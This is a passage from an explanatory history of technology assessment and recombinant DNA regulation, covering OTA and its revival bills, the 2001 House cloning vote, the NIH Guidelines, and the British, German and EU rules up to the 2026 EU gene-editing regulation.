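Donations funded the British office at first, and Parliament took over the cost a few years later. Its briefings go to members of both Houses, which may be one reason it has lasted. A new MP comes across them in the first few months, whereas a new member of Congress could serve for years without dealing with OTA. The British government still commissions its own larger studies, such as the 2012 Foresight report on computer trading, so Parliament's small office does not need to go into as much depth. Some European offices also bring lay people together to question experts and reach a considered view, which OTA's critics said it had no method for doing.

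### The cloning vote of 2001

Six years after OTA closed, the House of Representatives debated a ban on human cloning. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and a physician, wanted to outlaw somatic cell nuclear transfer in humans. This technique replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell, so that the egg develops as a copy of the cell's donor. Nearly everyone agreed on banning the birth of cloned babies, but Weldon's bill also banned making cloned embryos for medical research, with prison terms of up to ten years. A rival version would have allowed the research, required researchers to register, and ended its ban after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

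The House took up Weldon's bill on 31 July 2001, fifteen days after he introduced it, and allowed a little over two hours for the bill and its amendments. Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat and former scientist, told the chamber: "None of us is equipped to do so. We simply do not know enough." Peter Deutsch of Florida said that in nine years he had never seen the House less informed on any issue. Sue Myrick, speaking for the bill, pointed out that the Judiciary Committee had held days of hearings with leading scientists and ethicists. The members had some advice, though most had not heard it first-hand.

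The Congressional Record (2001) shows how members used the technical information they had. Deutsch said that researchers had just put stem cells into the spine of a paralysed primate, which then moved. Weldon replied that the press story he knew of concerned a rat and a different kind of stem cell, and that no other scientist had reviewed the video footage. Members moved on without settling the point. Another supporter of the ban relied on a magazine article to argue that adult cells could do the same work without cloning. Michael Capuano of Massachusetts read out a list of medical associations that wanted the research to continue, and said that members did not have time to learn the science. He chose whom to trust, as most people would, but some of those associations represented researchers with an interest in continuing the work.

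The rival version lost 178 to 249, and the ban passed 265 to 162, according to *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*. The House also agreed, without a recorded vote, that GAO should study within four years whether the new law needed changing. Arjunan (2001) noted in *House votes in favor of Human Cloning Prohibition Act* that the National Academy of Sciences was due to hold a meeting on human cloning the following week. The Senate put the bill on its calendar and took it no further.

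An OTA study would have taken far longer than fifteen days, but one requested when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in early 1997 would have been ready in good time. Members could have learned from it which animal had recovered and how far adult cells could replace embryonic ones, but not whether a cloned embryo deserves protection, which was the main thing dividing them.

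### Is information the problem, or the ability to judge it?

Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, saw the cloning debate as evidence that Congress needed the Office of Technology Assessment back, and he had a bill to revive it before the House that year, as Agres reported in *Informing Congress*. At a 2006 hearing, Holt said Congress had plenty of information but lacked the ability "to gauge the validity, credibility, and usefulness" of it, as quoted in the American Institute of Physics's *Is Congress Getting the S&T Analysis It Needs?* (2006).

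Congress seems to get plenty of advice. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center called it one of the most advised bodies in the world, and the cloning debate was full of scientific references. But in the exchange about the paralysed animal, both men had information, and the House had no one whose word on it both sides would accept.

Congress also has fewer staff who might judge technical advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, a research body that Congress commissioned to study its need for advice, found in 2019 that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and that committees held 63% fewer hearings in the 2015–16 Congress than in the 1979–80 one. These figures measure effort and don't show that the laws got worse.

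Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the 2006 hearing and had supported OTA, disputed how much members' ability to judge technical advice matters. He said that in many cases Congress had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act on it. His colleague Vern Ehlers thought Congress had managed without OTA "not particularly well, but not particularly badly either". Another Republican, Dana Rohrabacher, preferred to have experts from each side argue in front of the committee. That works when members can tell which expert is right, but Holt had complained that they often cannot.

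Holt and Boehlert were probably describing different kinds of votes. Advice from a source both sides trust can change the result when members share an aim but disagree about facts, as with airline safety. If they disagree about the aim, each side can use better information to strengthen its own case. OTA could provide trusted advice but could not make a majority want it, and the majority in 1995 did not want it.

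### Attempts to bring OTA back

The statute that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House voted to provide $6 million in 2019, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget after inflation, but the final spending law left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration did not evaluate a revival in its study that year because Congress had declined one for more than two decades. It proposed a larger role for GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and a small office to help committees hire scientists and use the advice they already receive.

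AI renewed interest in an office like OTA in 2026. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) both argued for one. On 29 October four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) quotes the lead sponsor, Mark Takano, as saying that Congress "cannot continue flying blind", an image that a Republican sponsor of the original OTA bill had used in 1972.

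The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and it could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). The deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness, but nobody can do an OTA-style study in two weeks. The Congressional Research Service also already gives quick answers. Experts borrowed from industry would know the technology well but might return to firms affected by their advice. The bill specified no funding, and its sponsors had about two months to pass it before that Congress ended.

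The Federation of American Scientists, whose chief executive endorsed the bill, warned on the day it was introduced that trust alone would not keep a new office open. In the Federation's view, OTA had earned both parties' trust and still closed because too few members of Congress ever used it.

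## Why did the United States govern recombinant DNA by guidelines and not by statute?

In the spring of 1977, people in Washington thought a law on genetic engineering was inevitable and argued only about its contents, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* Committees in both houses of Congress approved bills, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. American laboratories worked under guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had written for the scientists it funded, and they still did in 2026.

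Biologists make recombinant DNA with enzymes that cut DNA at exact points and leave ends that stick to any other piece cut in the same way. By the early 1970s they could join a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and copied the gene as it multiplied. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing an experiment that included putting DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. He postponed that part after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object. If altered bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might spread cancer-causing genes, make a toxin or resist antibiotics. Nobody could say how likely this was, and the experiments that could have answered the question were the ones that people feared, as Fredrickson (1991)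 explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson ran NIH from 1975 and made many of the decisions, so his histories are well informed but not neutral.

### The scientists' pause

In June 1973, at a Gordon Conference (part of a series of informal scientific meetings in New England), Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two of his listeners asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants who had not yet gone home voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and recommend action. They also voted to publish their letter, which *Science* printed in September.

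The Academy turned to Berg. In April 1974 he and six colleagues, including James Watson, met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strain did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Berg's group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international conference. Nobody could enforce the pause, but Cook-Deegan knows of no scientist who broke it.

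The conference met at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg invited about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from abroad, and 16 journalists, who agreed to file no stories until it ended. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. Its signatories, who included bacterial geneticists, doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

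By noon the next day they had agreed that most work could resume under safeguards matched to its presumed risk, but that some experiments should still wait. Four or five people voted against this, including Watson, who had signed the call for the pause but now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions.

Critics objected that scientists were judging their own risks. The scientists at Asilomar did have an interest in the answer, since their careers depended on resuming the research. Yet the rules they accepted slowed their own work, sent many of them looking for scarce secure laboratories, and turned out to be stricter than the hazard required. Their more damaging weakness was a lack of the right knowledge, which made them closer to the ignorant expert in the worked example than to the biased one. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, asked the members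 of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause one. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Looking back in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regretted the absence of infection specialists, who knew how improbable it was that the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, could become an epidemic germ.

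### How the Guidelines worked

NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee first met as the Asilomar conference ended, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and spent the rest of 1975 developing detailed rules from it. In December its members settled the last disputes over hazards by vote. Fredrickson, the new NIH director, who had barely heard of the enzymes used to cut DNA, then insisted on a public hearing, though the law did not require one. Lawyers, ethicists and consumer advocates joined scientists at the hearing in February 1976. Fredrickson issued the Guidelines on 23 June. The committee had recommended the rules, but he made the decision, as a physician from outside the field with superiors in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

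The Guidelines sorted experiments by presumed hazard and matched each class with two kinds of barrier. The first was physical containment, on four levels that Time's *Doomsday* described in 1977. P1 required only standard laboratory precautions, which sufficed for putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli*. A P3 laboratory had air locks, restricted entry and safety cabinets screened by curtains of flowing air. P4, for work such as experiments with animal tumour viruses, required a sealed building with staff showers and closed cabinets that staff reached into through attached gloves. The second barrier was biological. For some higher-risk work, scientists had to use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an idea that Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had pressed at Asilomar. NIH banned a few experiments outright, along with any release of recombinant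 organisms into the environment.

Each institution needed a local biosafety committee. Current rules call for at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. In 1976, though, American scientists did not want local colleagues second-guessing their plans, so an office at NIH interpreted the rules and had to approve every change to a project already under way. The office was badly understaffed and did much of its business by telephone.

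Early in 1977 two young researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes, one of them for insulin, in a plasmid that the advisory committee had approved in January but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan concludes that at least the insulin researcher began without understanding the difference between approval and certification. To comply with the detailed rules, he destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically less safe. NIH did not certify the first plasmid until that July. A reporter for *Science* made the breach public in September, and the Senate held hearings in November. Neither the university nor NIH took further action.

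The Guidelines were only a condition of NIH grants, so NIH could withdraw a grant but could not fine anyone, inspect a company or close a laboratory. At first the rules covered only research that NIH supported. After President Ford wrote to the federal agencies in September 1976, the other agencies that funded recombinant DNA research adopted the same rules.

The Guidelines did not bind private laboratories. The drug makers' association adopted them as its own standard, and Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) reported that most companies had chosen to comply. This is weak evidence, because firms had no duty to tell anyone what they were doing. When the NIH director testified to a House subcommittee in March 1977, two industry associations were still surveying their members to find out how much of this research they did (House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, *Bills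 H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). Companies also had a reason not to disclose their work, since NIH could offer only limited protection for trade secrets in anything they submitted.

### Eight citizens in Cambridge

On the day NIH released the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special recombinant DNA laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old opponent of the university, warned that something might crawl out of it, "such as a Frankenstein". On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a board to study the question.

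The city manager, James Sullivan, decided against a board of supporters and opponents, because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. In August he named nine residents, whom he described as laymen, and gave them two months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*. The board that reported had eight members. They took about five months and cross-examined experts from both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a German history of the dispute. Early in 1977 they recommended that P3 research go ahead. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had fought the project, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, both praised their work, The Harvard Crimson reported.

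In February the council overrode Vellucci and allowed the research under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The rules required safety training for staff and a place for laboratory technicians on the biosafety committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

Nobody could measure the hazard in 1976, including the board's members. They had the narrower job of judging whether the proposed precautions were good enough while experts disagreed, and they had months to question people who knew the weak points in each other's arguments. By comparison, the House had a little over two hours for its cloning debate in 2001. The board also improved the rules on the safety of the people who washed the glassware, which the scientists at Asilomar had less reason to think about.

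Cambridge had advantages that most places lack. Leading scientists on both sides lived nearby, and the board could evaluate the existing NIH rules instead of writing its own from scratch. The board was also not entirely lay, since at least one member, the philosopher Sheldon Krimsky, knew science policy professionally. Its conclusions were close to NIH's position, so it is unknown what would have happened if the eight citizens had told Harvard to stop permanently.

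### Why the bills failed

Other cities and several states were considering their own rules, and scientists feared that the rules would differ from place to place. The interagency committee prompted by Ford's letters found no existing law that would reach every laboratory. The nearest was a power to control communicable disease. The Environmental Defense Fund had urged the government to use it, but officials expected lawsuits, and many feared setting a precedent for regulating many other kinds of research. In March 1977 the committee recommended a new statute under which the health department would license laboratories and register projects. Fredrickson, who chaired the committee, defended its plan before both houses. In his Senate testimony, the *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (1977), he said that a common set of standards had to apply everywhere until scientists understood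 the hazards better.

Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger had already introduced the first of 12 bills on the subject in that Congress. On 1 April Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's version, S. 1217, and then rewrote it radically to give the rule-making power to a separate national commission. The Senate Human Resources Committee reported the bill in July. In October Senate majority leader Robert Byrd had it set aside on the calendar, and it never came to a vote.

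By then the scientists had organised. In February NIH had invited leading researchers to read passages from the draft bills, including the heavy penalties. A bad-tempered public forum at the National Academy of Sciences in March, where protesters sang "We shall not be cloned", ended any indifference among scientists. Norton Zinder, who had helped Berg write the 1974 call for a pause, told senators that governments and churches had a poor record of controlling intellectual work, and begged them not to hurry. Scientific societies appealed to Congress, which became less eager to legislate.

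In early 1978 Representative Paul Rogers tried something smaller. The bill he sponsored with Harley Staggers, H.R. 11192, would have lasted two years. Burke Zimmerman explained it for Rogers's subcommittee in *The Recombinant DNA Act*:

- The containment and experimental sections of the NIH Guidelines would bind everyone, public or private.
- The health secretary could revise them by regulation, after public comment, but they always had to be strict enough to protect health or the environment. He could exempt harmless work quickly, by order.
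- He could send inspectors, suspend the department's grants, impose a civil fine of $5,000 or ask a court for an injunction.
- A study commission with no regulatory power would examine long-term policy.

This bill would have created a regulatory framework with minimum standards and a sunset clause. The NIH director called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". Two House committees approved it in March and April 1978, but the full House never voted on it.

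In Zimmerman's account, members of Congress fought over procedure in the earlier bills, but nobody disputed that the NIH Guidelines would be the safety standards. Members proposed so many amendments on small administrative points that the bills stalled. He blamed much of the outside opposition on scientists who did not understand administrative law. That is partly fair, though the researchers had read the penalty clauses correctly.

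The sharpest dispute was over whether federal law should pre-empt, or displace, state and local law. University administrators lobbied hard for a single national rule, while environmental and public interest groups wanted places like Cambridge to stay free to demand more. Rogers's bill offered a compromise that allowed a stricter local rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. The definition of recombinant DNA also became part of the dispute, because states and cities would be left to regulate any experiment that Congress excluded from it.

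The evidence was also changing. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists pooled what they knew about the bacteria and plasmids in use and dismissed the idea that K-12 might become a dangerous gut germ. Their conclusion removed the most vivid fear behind the bills.

Lobbying, procedural quarrels and reassuring evidence all worked against legislation, so it is hard to say which of them stopped it. Lobbying alone does not explain the outcome, because H.R. 11192 stalled even though it had met many of the scientists' complaints and had the NIH director's support. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a much milder bill, which would only have required people outside the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress ignored that too. The Guidelines themselves probably mattered most. Members who might have felt obliged to act on an unregulated danger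 were instead being asked to extend rules that most laboratories already followed, and each proposed extension met opposition.

### Revising the rules

The Guidelines needed changing within six months of their release, but NIH had written no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson had avoided the formal procedures of the regulatory agencies because he wanted to move quickly as knowledge grew, yet the rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced rapidly. NIH had issued them before completing an environmental impact statement, a study that federal law requires before an agency takes an action likely to affect the environment, and opponents sued in May 1977. One group, Friends of the Earth, wanted a court to stop all recombinant research. The advisory committee finished a complete rewrite that September, but hearings, extra meetings of virus and plant specialists,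 and a close review by the health secretary's lawyers took another fifteen months.

The revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979 and included a procedure for amendment. Anyone could propose a change, which had to be published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the committee met. The committee then discussed the proposal and the public's comments in open session, and the NIH director decided. The health secretary took over appointing members and added 14, six of whom were not biologists. This partly answered the complaint that scientists were judging their own work. Most of the advisers were still scientists, but they now had to argue in public, in front of colleagues with no stake in the experiments.

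Once NIH had a procedure for changing the guidelines, it relaxed them quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. It relaxed the rules again that November. In July 1981, after a request from representatives of the local committees, it exempted most work with K-12 from the guidelines.

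In April 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 call for a pause, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group under Susan Gottesman disagreed, and she drafted an alternative that simplified the rules, kept them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money and required advance review of certain experiments. On 8 February 1982 the committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3. The feared dangers had mostly faded by then, so the vote suggests that the committee was not serving only researchers' convenience.

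None of the dangers debated at Asilomar had materialised by the time Fredrickson wrote in 1991. This supports the decision to relax the rules, but it is weaker evidence about whether the system would have caught a real hazard, since no hazard of the kind it was designed for had arisen.

### Gene therapy and the end of federal review

The grant condition faced a harder test in 1980, when Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. This breached both the Guidelines and the rules on human subjects. Cline resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and had to attach the investigation report to his NIH grant applications for three years. NIH could punish him for conduct abroad because he needed its funds at home. It would have had much less power over a privately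 funded clinic.

As worry about laboratory accidents subsided, the advisory committee began publicly reviewing trials of gene therapy, which treats patients by inserting genes. It had considered 149 proposed trials by December 1996. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials under its own statutory powers, and in 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee as redundant. After protests he kept it but cut its membership from 25 to 15. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* recounts that in 2016 NIH limited the committee's review to unusual cases, on the advice of an Institute of Medicine panel. In April 2019 NIH stopped reviewing individual trials and left them to the FDA and the local committees. It also renamed the advisory committee and broadened its role to cover emerging biotechnologies.

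The Guidelines themselves remained in force. On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace them, *Request for Comment* (2026), and took comments until 19 October. It had issued no final version by early December. The draft would expand coverage from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general, including natural germs that cause human disease, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. According to the comparison NIH (2026) released with the draft, local committees could let a few members approve low-risk work on the whole committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid, and institutions would have to post all their incident reports online. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text.

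The policy would still be a condition of NIH grants. An institution with any NIH funding would have to apply it to all its research of this kind, whoever paid for the project. A company with no NIH funding would again be free to ignore it, and NIH asked the public how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

The newest American rules on synthetic DNA leave the same gap. Companies now make DNA to order, and some laboratories have machines that print it on the bench, so a buyer might obtain the genes of a dangerous virus without handling the virus. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy, due to apply in full from October 2027, that requires researchers with federal life science grants to buy synthetic DNA and the machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. A 2024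 framework also relied on grant conditions, but its checks were weaker. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, points out that privately funded laboratories and individuals remain uncovered, and asks Congress for a law that would reach them. In November two bills with sponsors from both parties were pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House.

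In 1977 scientists mostly fought a statute, whereas the large American DNA suppliers have now endorsed one covering the whole market. If screening is required only as a condition of grants, the firms that pay for it compete with firms that can skip it because they sell only to private customers.

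## What happened where recombinant DNA was put under law?

British law covered private laboratories from 1978, without a new Act of Parliament. In 1990 Germany passed a statute on genetic engineering, and the European Community adopted two directives that bound all its member states. Regulators in these places had much the same science as the Americans, but the rules differed in whom they covered, what role they gave outsiders and how easy they proved to relax.

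### A general Act that already applied

The British Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in July 1974, the same month Berg's group called for a pause. The Act had nothing to do with genetics. Sirrs's *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* describes the older law as five Acts for particular industries and almost 500 detailed regulations, which left about 8 million workers, including people in schools and hospitals, without statutory protection. The 1974 Act gave all employers a general duty to protect their workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, which means weighing the risk against the cost, time and trouble of reducing it. It also let ministers make regulations for particular hazards, and it set up a Health and Safety Commission and a Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose inspectors could prosecute.

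This was a framework statute that applied to drug companies and universities alike, but British scientists still needed someone to tell them which precautions were enough. A first working party, under Lord Ashby, reported that the technique promised great benefits if researchers took due care. A second, under Robert Williams, wrote a code of practice and proposed a standing advisory group and a legal duty to notify experiments, according to Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*. Taylor praises the system, but he was secretary to the HSE's own advisory committee and so is not an independent judge of it.

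The education secretary, Shirley Williams, named the first 13 members of the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) on 8 December 1976, as Hansard (1976), Parliament's official record, shows. Most were professors or heads of laboratories, and two came from the companies Beecham and ICI. She promised that members representing employees would follow, and the full group also had members for the public interest. Its terms of reference gave it six tasks:

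- advise people doing genetic manipulation, starting from the Williams code of practice;
- keep assessing risks and precautions, including new techniques and new methods of containment;
- stay in contact with government departments, the HSE and the group that advised on dangerous germs;
- keep records of secure laboratories and of safety officers' qualifications;
- advise on general safety matters, such as health monitoring and staff training;
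- report at least once a year.

None of these tasks included approving or forbidding an experiment. GMAG's advice gained legal weight in 1978, when regulations under the 1974 Act required laboratories to notify both GMAG and the HSE of their work. HSE inspectors could then use GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory was meeting its general duty under the Act. The committee could revise the guidance without going back to Parliament, but the general duty applied regardless of its decisions, so the Act in effect limited the experts' discretion. In July 1980 an MP asked whether ministers would have to approve any relaxation. The minister did not say, but he pointed out that the experiments would still be subject to the Act (Hansard, 1980).

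### Scoring an experiment

GMAG assessed risk by rating three things, a method often called the Brenner scheme after Sydney Brenner. *Access* was the chance that the altered organism or its DNA would get into a person and survive there. *Expression* was the chance that the inserted gene would work and make its protein. *Damage* was the chance that the protein would then do harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory puts a toxin gene into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. Assessors rate access at one in a million, because the strain can hardly live outside the laboratory, expression at one in a thousand, and damage at one, because the toxin would certainly cause harm. The product is one in a billion. A strain that thrives in the gut would raise the access figure, and a gene for a harmless protein would lower the damage figure. Assessors matched each result to one of four levels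 of laboratory containment.

The scheme made scientists say which barrier they were relying on, which is useful when nobody can measure the total risk. But the ratings were informed guesses, and multiplying three of them can make the result look more exact than it is. The University of York tells its researchers that the scheme is no longer sufficient, because in many cases it did not reliably indicate the containment an experiment needed, especially as modifications became more complex.

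Assessors now make qualitative arguments about risk. The Irish EPA's *Risk Assessment Class 1 Example* covers a laboratory that puts genes from the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* into a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*. It places the work in Class 1, for no or negligible risk, because the strain and the plasmids have a long record of safe use and the new genes are unlikely to cause disease or help the *E. coli* survive in the wild.

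### The handover of 1984 and the rules today

By the early 1980s companies were taking up the technique, and GMAG, which grew out of the research councils, was no longer suited to the job. Peter Brooke, an education minister, told the Commons that experts increasingly agreed that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", according to Hansard. After consulting the organisations affected, the government abolished GMAG and had the Health and Safety Commission set up an Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation in 1984. Taylor describes its members as coming from employers and workers, along with scientific and medical specialists. Unlike GMAG, it seems to have had no separate seats for the wider public.

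By then the 1978 regulations were out of date. They covered only the making of an altered organism, so a factory that grew it in bulk or a farmer who planted it had no duty to notify anyone. They also covered only DNA carried into a cell by a vector such as a plasmid, according to Stewart's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*, and scientists had since learned to insert DNA directly. Voluntary notification filled part of the gap until new regulations were made in 1989. These required 90 days' notice before any release into the environment, but let laboratories and factories report low-risk work afterwards, once a year. Ministers could tighten some rules and relax others in one document because both changes needed only regulations.

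They have used the same power several times since. According to the preamble to the *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 1992*, the minister adopted the Health and Safety Commission's proposals without modification, after the Commission had consulted. Parliament had delegated the power to a minister who in practice took the text from a specialist body. New regulations followed in 2000, with amendments in 2002, 2005 and 2010. In 2014 the government merged these four sets into one.

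The 2014 regulations are still in force under the 1974 Act. Laboratories must assess every use, and the HSE sorts the work into four classes. Class 1 work needs no individual notification, class 2 work needs it, and classes 3 and 4 need both notification and consent. The HSE keeps a public register of the premises. By the ten-year test, the Act and the notification system are durable, though almost none of the 1978 text survives.

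### Germany's commission of members and experts

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, can set up an inquiry commission in which outside experts sit beside members and vote. A quarter of the members can require one. In spring 1984 the Social Democrats and the Greens each asked for a commission on genetic engineering, and the Bundestag set one up with a deadline of the end of 1986 to report. Its tasks included proposing safety standards for industry and useful areas for public research, and examining how far scientists should apply the techniques to human cells. The Bundestag counts it among the large commissions that made this form of advice known to the public.

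The commission reported on 19 January 1987. Its members had questioned experts for more than two years, so the criticism made of OTA, that legislators never read its studies, hardly applied to them. According to the Bundestag, ministries spent the following years discussing with scientists, industry and the federal states whether Germany needed a law. The full parliament did not vote on the commission's recommendations until 26 October 1989, as the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992) records.

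Eleven days later an appeal court in the state of Hesse halted a plant where the chemical company Hoechst planned to make insulin with altered bacteria. The judges held that such plants could not operate until the legislature passed a law on the technology. Industry now needed a statute as much as its critics did, and the Gene Technology Act followed in the summer of 1990. The commission had given members the knowledge to write the law, but the court's ruling was probably the reason they passed it when they did.

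Germany's act soon needed changing. In February 1992 a parliamentary committee was already hearing experts on amendments, and it widened a study of biological safety to cover foreign rules and how they worked in practice, the Bundestag reported. Parliament had to pass another law in 1993 to simplify the act's procedures, whereas Britain made comparable changes by regulation.

### Two European directives

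The European Community's first directive of 1990, on the "contained use" of altered microbes in laboratories and factories, caused comparatively little trouble. It drew on the British approach and on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about microbes too weak to survive outside their tanks.

The second dealt with deliberate release, meaning field trials and the sale of products that are or contain genetically modified organisms (GMOs). A country could approve a field trial itself. To sell a product, a company applied to one national authority, which sent the file to the authorities in all the other countries. If any of them objected and talks failed, the Commission put the matter to a committee of national representatives. A single approval would open the whole market, but any government could delay that approval.

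In 1991, Taylor reported that industry feared a "disguised moratorium", and that there was unease about the directive regulating the technique and not the product, as if an altered plant were riskier than the same plant produced by ordinary breeding. He conceded that knowledge about releases was thin and compared the debate to that of 1976. The evidence that had reassured regulators about *E. coli* in the laboratory did not show how a herbicide-resistant crop might affect its wild relatives.

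A new directive replaced the release rules in 2001, and two regulations in 2003 added requirements on food, labelling and traceability. The 2001 directive exempted plants altered by older methods of mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. Gene editing, which became common a decade later, can make a single mutation at a chosen spot without adding foreign DNA.

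On 25 July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover methods of mutagenesis that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. A breeder therefore needed a GMO licence to sell a plant altered with a gene-editing tool, but not to sell one with the identical change made by irradiating thousands of seeds.

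That licence was almost impossible to get. An applicant had to supply a test that could identify the modification, and no test can tell an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an article by two legal scholars, calls the result a "de facto regulatory limbo".

### The 2026 regulation

In 2019 the Council of the European Union asked the European Commission to study plants made with new genomic techniques. The study, published in 2021, found the GMO laws unfit for these plants, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* became law on 17 June 2026. It covers plants made by changing the plant's own DNA or adding DNA from species it could be crossed with, and divides them into two categories.

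Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. The regulation limits the size and number of changes. Small insertions and substitutions may involve no more than 20 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, while deletions may be of any size. Once an authority has verified that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GMO laws. Seed bags must be labelled and the varieties listed in a public database, but food made from them needs no label, according to Verfassungsblog. Organic farmers may not use these plants.

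Category 2 contains all the other plants the regulation covers. Under the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), they still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and a member state may ban their cultivation. Any covered plant designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide goes into category 2, however small the change. According to the regulation's preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique, but the law that applies still depends on the technique, and the restriction does not cover such crops if they were bred conventionally.

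According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then. Before the regulation applies, the Commission must adopt detailed acts on how to verify a plant's category. It can also adjust the numerical limits and the list of excluded traits as the science changes, a power the legislature never gave it for the 2001 exemption.

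### Was the European law hard to change?

| | Legal basis | Who must comply | Outsiders' part | How the rules eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grant condition, 1976 | Institutions with federal money | Non-biologists on the advisory committee, more from 1979 | NIH director's decisions, from 1979 |
| Britain, contained use | Regulations under the 1974 Act | Every employer | Union members, and public members until 1984 | New guidance, then new regulations |
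| Germany | Statute of 1990 | Everyone working with GMOs | Members and experts on the inquiry commission | Amending statute, 1993 |
| EU, releases | Directives of 1990 and 2001 | Anyone releasing or selling GMOs | National governments and elected members | New regulation adopted in 2026, applying in 2028 |

The new rules will apply almost ten years after the 2018 ruling. NIH took about two and a half years to make the first major revision of its guidelines, and its director thought that was slow. Many scientists and breeders blame the law's wording. They argue that a law written around one technique treats every later technique as suspect until legislators amend it.

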